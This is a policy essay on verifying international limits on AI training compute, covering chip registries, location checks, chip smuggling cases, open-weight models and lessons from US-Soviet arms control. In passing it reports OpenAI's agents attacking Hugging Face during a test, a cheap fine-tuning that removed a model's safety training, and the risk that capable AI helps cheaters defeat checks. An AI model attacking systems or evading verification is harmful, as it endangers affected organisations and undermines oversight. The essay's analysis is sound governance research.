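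The comparison with nuclear material works well for the supply of chips but less well for how customers use them. Enrichment leaves radioactive particles that inspectors can find on a wiped surface years later, whereas a chip that has run a forbidden program looks like any other chip. Uranium is also part of the bomb itself, so a government that gives up its uranium gives up the weapon too, but model weights can be moved elsewhere while the chips that produced them stay in place. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, while the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling.

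Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, was among the first to examine closely what nuclear inspection implies for AI. He reviewed the systems used to verify non-proliferation, arms limits between Washington and Moscow, and nuclear test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure, and together they caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker earlier systems did fail, as in Iraq. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because few attempts are known and undetected violations can't be counted.

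Baker concluded that, with preparation, governments could reduce the problems of inspecting AI chips to ones they had managed before. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. They would also need to start a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly after a scare. The nuclear record supports starting with a limited system, since the IAEA's inspectors began with research reactors and each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. But that growth took decades, and Baker acknowledged that governments were less willing to pay for AI security than for nuclear security.

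### What a data centre would have to accept

Belfield would let companies train very large models under supervision. Each government would first regulate its own developers. A company planning a run above 10²⁶ FLOP would notify the government, and might later need a risk assessment and permission. It would also have to protect its model weights, report how it used its largest data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would then harmonise these national rules, check that countries applied them and help spread the benefits of AI. Its inspectors might open randomly chosen racks of chips to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

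The penalty in this plan is commercial. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Belfield expects this to hurt because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile. He also thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and leave out China, because of Chinese anger over existing export controls and fears of espionage. Leaving out China would make the agency easier to set up but much less useful, since neither of the two leading AI powers could use it to learn what the other was training.

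*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would physically prevent large training runs. A chip would count its own operations and stop when it reached the number its licence allowed. Its owner would then need a new licence from a national regulator or a treaty body. Governments would also limit how quickly chips could exchange data, register chips from the factory onwards and make cloud companies identify the customers who rent large amounts of compute.

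A data centre in this system would need licences from an outside authority to keep working. That would make enforcement almost automatic, but whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's computers. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement through such equipment. Few governments would install it without this shared control.

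The most drastic plan is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so the draft limits the amount of computation used in training. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training normally means further training of a model after its main run, but the draft also counts any new training of a model that existed before the treaty.

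A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to report it in advance and hand over the training code. A new International Superintelligence Agency could refuse permission, monitor the run or pause it. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

The draft also covers any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these chips into declared buildings and register them. They would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction. Inspectors could monitor the buildings continuously. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have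 to switch them off.

The agency could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, if a majority of its 15-member council agreed. The council would include the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but they would have no veto. A country could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. These terms would close two of the gaps that North Korea and Iran exposed in the nuclear regime.

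As a last resort, a member could attack a data centre, even in a country that had never joined. This power follows from the belief that a single violation could kill everyone, but it also gives governments a strong reason to stay out or to hide chips. If the register leaked, attackers could use it as a list of targets, as they could inspectors' findings in Iran.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) keep the limits of 10²⁴ FLOP and 16 chips but put the United States and China in charge. Each could run its own checks on the other, and the two would then bring in other countries, by pressure if necessary. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Their plan is more realistic about the countries whose consent matters most,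 but they admit that the political will for it does not exist.

### How many chips inspectors would have to find

The size of a forbidden training run determines how hard it is to detect. Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on average, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, and a run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

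| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Rule at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | The draft treaty requires developers to report larger runs |
| 10²³ | 29 | The draft treaty bans larger post-training runs |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | The draft treaty bans all larger runs |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above this size |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Belfield's supervision begins |

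A data centre might use about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The 290 chips would draw about 0.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket, and would fit in a single room.

The draft treaty's exemption for small clusters makes sense on these figures. Sixteen chips would take almost five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, though they could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² in 18 days. To break the ban in 100 days, a developer would have to combine about 18 such clusters. The draft forbids networking exempt chips in this way and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

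Better algorithms would make the limits less effective over time by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about four and a half years. Some later estimates put the decline at a much faster rate.

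| Fall in required compute each year | Years until 290 chips can do the work of 29,000 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 |

A treaty that took five years to negotiate could therefore ban training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP when smaller runs could already produce the capabilities it was meant to prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to lower the limits whenever tests show that a model has reached a known level of performance with less compute. The draft treaty would let the head of its agency change the limits immediately, subject to a council vote within 30 days.

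Lowering the limits works only for a while, because each cut brings many more owners under inspection. A ban at 10²² FLOP would require inspectors to look for as few as three chips. Both of the superintelligence treaties therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. Such research is harder to police than training, since a few people can develop a useful idea with little equipment. The draft treaty suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work and live, which would intrude on the private life that human rights law protects. Its position is consistent, but its limits can last only if inspectors have power over researchers as well as chips.

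### Which checks work today

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of checks, each of which might eventually detect violations on its own. Three use equipment in or beside the chips, and three rely on people and intelligence agencies. The methods that could reveal the most about a computation are the least ready for use.

| Check | What it could show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Companies could report sales now, but no global registry exists |
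| Site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Counting is possible now; finding hidden changes to a chip needs research |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are and how much power they use | Available, but only as a supplement |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | The basic method is simple; making it secure is harder |
| Activity reports from the chip | What the chip has computed | Research |
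| Network taps and power meters | Whether declared work matches the chips' activity | Research |
| Review and rerunning of training records | Whether a model came from the declared code and data | Research, if the developer is trying to deceive |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Nearly ready, but of uncertain reliability |

A registry would record each chip from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips, because inspectors would struggle to find a secret data centre once the chips were inside it. The argument is strong for new chips, but customers already own very large numbers of older ones. A registry started today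 would have to rely on those customers to declare their chips, and Iraq exploited the same weakness in nuclear inspections.

Satellite images can show where large data centers are, but not what the computers inside are doing. A power meter at the site reveals more, because training a model and running it can produce different patterns of electricity use. Neither method would help much with 290 chips in an office building.

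To check where a chip is, a trusted computer sends it an encrypted question and measures how long the answer takes, since signals take longer to travel farther. A chip diverted to China would answer tens of milliseconds later than one in Europe, not the few microseconds Belfield gives, because signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must travel both ways. A delay that large is easy to measure. A smuggler could make a nearby chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make a distant one answer faster than light allows. The smuggler could also try to extract the chip's secret key and answer from another machine, or leave the chip disconnected.

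Activity reports would require a secure processor inside or beside each chip to record its calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect tamper-resistant versions to take several years of research. Manufacturers could add licences that count operations to some existing chips within about a year through a software update, but a skilled government could probably defeat them. A company could also evade a limit on each chip by dividing one large run among many chips, so inspectors would need to add up the work across all of them.

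To let inspectors review its training records, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random and repeat those parts of the training on computers they trusted. If they started from one saved copy and arrived at the next, they would have good evidence that the record was genuine. Companies would object to showing outsiders their code and data, so researchers are looking for ways to run this check without revealing either.

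Inspectors would also have to check that the records were complete. They could compare the work a company declared with the total its chips could have done, much as nuclear inspectors balance a plant's material accounts. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a secret run on 290 of them would use 0.29% of the capacity. A power meter accurate to 1% could miss it, because the meter's error could be more than three times that share. A secret run on 29,000 chips would use 29% of the capacity, which even crude measurements should reveal.

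Baker and colleagues are optimistic only about verifying activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. Their proposals could work for Belfield's threshold if the research succeeds. They would help much less with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, which someone could break with a few hundred chips.

Whistleblowers may do more than equipment at first, since a large secret project needs many engineers and any of them could report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowing is less reliable in a dictatorship, where an engineer may fear for relatives, or in a small project whose staff believe in its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also warns that highly capable AI might help a cheat defeat the checks,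 a problem with no nuclear counterpart.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a full-scale trial of chip tracking, though they rely on companies and national customs officers rather than international inspectors. In 2024 Belfield thought smuggling was relatively limited, but later prosecutions make that view hard to defend.

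In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers and that at least $510 million worth reached China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* describes how the men allegedly deceived inspectors by setting up dummy servers in Super Micro boxes while the real machines were already on their way. Super Micro was not charged and said the men had broken its rules. Nvidia called existing enforcement "rigorous and effective" and said it did not provide support for diverted machines.

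The charges are allegations, but there have been other cases. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Federal agents later arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

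At the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 per H100, the 290 chips needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $9 million. The Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted servers worth more than 50 times as much. Servers cost more than the chips in them, and some of these contained newer, more expensive chips, but even a tenth of that value would have bought enough H100s to break the proposed ban. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $900 million, so smugglers would have to combine several diversions as large as the alleged Super Micro one and power the chips in one place.

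These cases show that inspectors must test the machines as well as count them. A location check could have exposed the dummy servers, because an empty box cannot respond to an encrypted query. Supporters of chip tracking can also reply that American authorities found the schemes, and that smugglers pay more and get less help with maintenance. This is a good defence of controls meant to slow a rival down, but not of a treaty that must prevent every dangerous run, since a few hundred missing chips could be enough for one.

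Congress has been working on stronger controls, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a statement from the bill's supporters that it requires location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not force companies to add tracking technology or a remote off switch. The second account is more specific, explaining that companies could meet the requirement with their existing security practices. If it is right, the bill would produce more reports about where chips went but might not provide the independent check needed to detect dummy servers like those alleged.

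Two other bills deal with different routes. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports. The White House added provisions on Chinese customers who use American chips in data centres abroad, which involves no smuggling. The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put all three bills into the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it.

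### Copied weights and open models

Counting chips cannot bring back a model whose weights someone has already stolen or published. In 2024 Belfield noted that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. To the objection that models can be copied, he replies that the training run is still physical, even though the model is not. He is right that controlling training limits which models exist to be copied, but this only helps with future models, and inspectors would have to catch the run before it finished.

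Developers have already released capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and by late 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months. A lag that short would give governments little time to respond to a danger that first appeared in a closed model. However, benchmark scores may make the gap look smaller than it is in practical work, and a company can stop publishing its weights at any time.

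Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures exceed the threshold at which they would ban new training. Their agreement would let people keep using existing models, so it would freeze the technology near its present level without removing what is already public.

Gomes, a Brazilian government adviser, takes DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that export controls alone cannot stop capable models from appearing. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. If the committee is right, R1 is stronger evidence that advanced chips got past the controls than that developers can do without them.

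Altering a finished model takes far less compute than making one. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this with both an open model and a closed one, which they altered through its developer's service. The closed model's developer could at least shut that service down. Gomes wants secure hardware that would check how people run and modify open models. That could work in large data centres, but many open models now run on ordinary computers that people won't replace to comply with a treaty.

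Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, also needs little compute. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, taking a model with 32 billion parameters through them twice would require:

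6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers in about three days, without breaking any limit in the draft treaty. The usual reply is that the smaller model rarely surpasses the stronger one overall, so a limit on the strongest models also limits what others can distil from them. That is persuasive if the limit takes effect before anyone builds a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, its developer would have to stop outsiders from collecting its answers in bulk.

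Inference, or running a trained model, creates further difficulties. Some models give better answers when they use more compute on each question, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while running in a test, so limiting the size of training runs would not by itself have prevented the attack. Inspectors may also struggle to distinguish inference from training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the better ones, so much of the computation looks like ordinary use.

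The draft treaty would allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips, since chips usually need to exchange more data for training than for inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got similar results, which makes slowing the connections less promising. Belfield's pre-release tests would address some of the danger from inference, but only for models that developers submit.

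### What chips can buy

An AI agreement could offer its members chips, which many governments want, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology. Gomes cites a study that found large public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that AI uses. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%, so guaranteed access would be valuable to most other countries. Access would also be easier to withdraw than a reactor, because customers need new chips every few years.

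But a country can get many of AI's benefits without owning advanced chips, by renting computing time abroad or downloading an open model. The price of using a model about as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures that Gomes quotes. Countries that wanted nuclear power had no such substitute for reactors. A government that mainly wants AI for schools and hospitals may therefore see little reason to admit inspectors, although one that wants to train its own models has more to gain from admitting them.

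American policy has also made the offer less credible. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported in January that the Trump administration would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China and that the US government would receive 25%. The administration did not require inspection of Chinese data centres in return. By December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s, and Congress was preparing tighter limits. Chinese officials who saw both changes within a year would have little reason to think that accepting inspectors would secure a lasting supply.

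Belfield points out that his plan would give China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not. For that to work, the United States would have to promise chips in exchange for inspection and keep the promise through changes of government. China is also investing heavily in its own chips, and if that investment succeeds, the offer will lose value. An agreement that relies on chips as a reward would therefore appeal more to countries that need to import them than to China, which would want assurance that American developers were under the same limits.

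## Arms limits negotiated between rivals

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep a weapon that its other members give up. In the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side accepted limits because the other did, and they checked each other directly rather than through an international agency. China would want the kind of assurance that the two spent decades learning to give each other, so an AI agreement between the United States and China would probably look more like these treaties than like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

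### What satellites could count, 1963 to 1979

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. That August, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, but underground tests were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases and Khrushchev offered two or three, so the treaty left underground tests out.

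In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing the number of missiles and bombers, but the talks failed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success of a similar idea to better spy satellites. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, and later to one. The other agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which on land were mostly concrete silos that a satellite could photograph. Each country would verify compliance by "national technical means", which covers satellites, radars and other equipment that works without entering the other's territory. Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide launchers from it.

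But satellites could detect silos, not the warheads inside. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew under the 1972 freeze. To address this, SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every launcher for a type of missile as having several warheads once a country had tested that type with them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Senate never voted on the treaty, but both countries largely kept to its limits until 1986. A limit on training compute has the same weakness as the freeze, because it covers what outsiders can measure and developers can increase what it leaves out.

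### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all of the two sides' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of them travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss at night, so this time the parties needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

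The second round settled on a narrower arrangement of visits to listed sites and a permanent inspection post outside one missile factory in each country. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Americans spent two decades outside the Russian factory X-raying any container big enough for a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The equipment could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded by then that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

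START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, went further and cut the long-range nuclear arsenals. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counting every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number, and allowed a dozen kinds of inspection. It expired in December 2009.

### How New START counted warheads

New START, which took effect in February 2011, set three limits.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each country |
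|---|---|
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 |
| Warheads on those missiles, plus one for each deployed bomber | 1,550 |
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 |

For missiles, the treaty counted the warheads actually on board instead of using START's assigned figures. Bombers aren't normally kept loaded with nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead. Sixty bombers that could carry 16 weapons each, or 960 in total, would have counted as 60. Both governments knew the rule undercounted what bombers could carry, and accepted it because it applied to both sides.

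Twice a year, each side gave the other figures on its forces, including their locations. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when one moved or changed status. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Satellites provided an independent check. Each side could also make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

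At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end to show them the warheads under a cover, which let the inspectors count the objects without seeing their designs. If the hosts claimed an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a radiation detector.

Inspecting one missile per visit works well against large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, secretly puts two extra warheads on some of them, and faces ten random inspections a year.

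| Missiles with extra warheads | Extra warheads | Share of the 1,550 limit | Chance that inspectors find one within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 40 | 80 | 5% | 65% |
| 160 | 320 | 21% | 99% |

The inspectors would probably miss the smallest violation, but ten extra warheads would barely affect the balance between two arsenals of this size. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the United States in the first INF talks, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it detected a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Random checks would be much less reassuring for AI if a single secret training run could produce a decisive advantage or a catastrophe.

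### How New START ended

The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, notes that some experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating over weapons the treaty left out, such as Russia's shorter-range ones. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

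In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which ended the data exchanges and ruled out restarting inspections. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* groups the suspension with three earlier agreements that governments had abandoned, including the INF Treaty. President Putin complained that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such places. A country at war does have reason to worry about what inspectors might see, though the argument was also convenient for a government losing patience with the treaty.

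American intelligence could still watch silos and submarines, but it could no longer check how many warheads a missile carried. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House gives two main reasons why nobody had extended or replaced it: the war in Ukraine, and American concern that China's growing arsenal would leave the United States with too few weapons.

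China's arsenal also makes it harder to set numerical limits. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but if each of three countries wants as many warheads as the other two combined, no numbers above zero will satisfy all of them. AI has only two leading powers for now, so in this respect it resembles the nuclear rivalry of 1972 more than that of 2026.

### Why such agreements are rare

Rivals agree to limit arms less often than one would expect, given that limits would save both sides money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country could remove that fear by allowing inspections. They think countries often refuse inspections because inspectors learn other things as well. A visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

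An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. In their model, one country might secretly arm while the other watches. If we leave out a small discount for delay, the first requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the other side can react, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two countries' combined gain from an agreement, which the watching country can use to reward compliance. G is the cheating country's gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheating country can expect to lose, either because monitors detect its effort or because the effort succeeds and comes to light. The right side is the expected profit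 from cheating.

Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of quick success, monitors need to detect at least 37.5% of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 30%, they need to detect about 71%. Suppose also that any monitoring that detects more than half would expose the monitored country's defences. An agreement is then possible when the chance of quick success is 20%, but not when it is 30%. Faster technology can therefore rule out an agreement even when neither side has become more hostile.

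The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this account. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and inspectors would have had to look closely. Britain opposed close inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors even though he had stopped his weapons programmes by 1996, and American officials took his resistance as a sign of guilt.

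The INF talks are the most useful test because the same two rivals first failed to agree on the missiles, then reached a deal on them after the proposed inspections changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds, so the change in inspections may explain only part of the success. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role, arguing that uncertainty over a new leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. Governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons can also cite the risk of spying as an excuse, so it is hard to tell from their statements how much the fear of exposure mattered.

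### What an inspector would learn in an AI laboratory

Inspections would reveal more at an AI laboratory than at a missile base. A missile inspector can't leave with the missile, but an inspector who learned how a company trains its models, or copied the weights, would leave with part of the capability. Visits to an American laboratory might also reveal military work or unfixed software flaws that its models had found. A Chinese laboratory might have to show which of its chips were smuggled, giving the United States the evidence to close those smuggling routes.

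Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two features of a technology that affect its control. If military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces, closer inspection exposes more about both. AI has both problems. Large data centres are easier to recognise, which is one reason so many proposals concentrate on them.

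Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to ease the conflict. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a country was complying, if both sides trusted it to resist infiltration. Better satellites or sensors could make some visits unnecessary. Open societies are easier to monitor from outside, and inspections are less risky where civilian companies own the sites and the press already reports on them. These conditions describe American AI companies better than Chinese ones, so the United States might lose less from inspection in general but more from the theft of its methods.

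The INF solution was to narrow what inspectors had to establish. An inspector who needs to know only whether a data centre is running a training job above an agreed size doesn't have to understand the job. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that could help. A developer could run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other side that the result was genuine, without showing the data. This would protect secrets much better than an inspection in person. It would not prove that the developer had accounted for all its data or computers, so some outside check on the hardware would still be necessary.

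### Advice from nuclear specialists

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) complains that people designing checks for AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors look inside a country for signs that civilian nuclear material has gone missing. Rivals who limit their own weapons write a protocol for each agreement, which may involve intrusive visits, as the INF Treaty did, or only remote sensors. Panda and McKeon also think that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI.

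When governments are unsure what a rival can do, they find it hard to stop fearing the worst, as Washington never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Even imperfect verification can reduce that fear. Nitze's standard shows how much uncertainty a government might accept about warheads, but nobody has set an equivalent for AI, which would require some agreement on how much secret training would be dangerous.

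Negotiators must next define their terms and work out how the limits will apply. New START's totals would have changed by hundreds if the treaty had defined the same bombers differently. Negotiators on AI would have to decide whether further training of an old model counts as a new run, and whether two companies that share results are training one model or two. A seemingly minor ambiguity could allow a company to double the size of its training run.

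Panda and McKeon also want technical work to begin before an agreement is politically possible, with technical advisers ready and experts from different countries exchanging ideas on verification. The history of nuclear test limits supports this. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which helped settle the dispute. An international group of seismologists had been designing a worldwide monitoring network since 1976, two decades before governments finished negotiating the comprehensive test ban that uses it.

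### Do rivals need parity or a fright?

In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) argues that past strategic arms agreements came about either because the two sides were already roughly equal or because the weaker one decided that it could not win and accepted a lasting disadvantage. SALT and New START are examples of agreements between rough equals. Japan accepted a lasting disadvantage in 1922, when it agreed to a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one.

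The Soviet Union signed the 1963 test ban even though the United States had about seven times as many nuclear warheads. The treaty restricted testing but did not cap any country's arsenal, and the Soviet Union went on building warheads. Parity seems to matter much more for agreements that set how strong each side may be than for those that remove a shared danger.

Equality between two countries is also hard to judge. In 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based missile launchers and the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each could claim a good result. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments have sought disarmament, stability and advantage from such agreements, often all at once, and that the Nixon administration did so with the ABM Treaty. According to Mahmood, China produces about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States, but its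 best laboratories are only six to twelve months behind. Negotiators would first have to agree on which of these gaps mattered.

Rivals have negotiated seriously without a recent scare, contrary to another common claim. The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year, but SALT came a decade later and New START followed no comparable scare. The tension of 1983 at first set negotiations back, when the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks. Fear helped governments agree quickly on simple measures, but limits on whole arsenals also required a way to count the weapons.

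The recent American and Chinese record is similar. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, states that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to begin a government dialogue on AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, so the attack cannot explain that agreement. It may help explain why the two governments added a channel in September for reporting AI incidents.

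### Where American and Chinese talks stand

President Biden and President Xi endorsed official talks on AI in November 2023, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a less visible and more detailed exchange that month. Brookings and Tsinghua had been bringing experts together since 2019. The experts found that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary. They also agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings (2025) reports that Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in Lima in November 2024.

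Agreeing to the principle required little of either government, since neither wanted a machine to make the decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) points out that the principle has no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account. The principle also does not address the subtler danger that a commander under pressure may simply approve whatever an AI system recommends.

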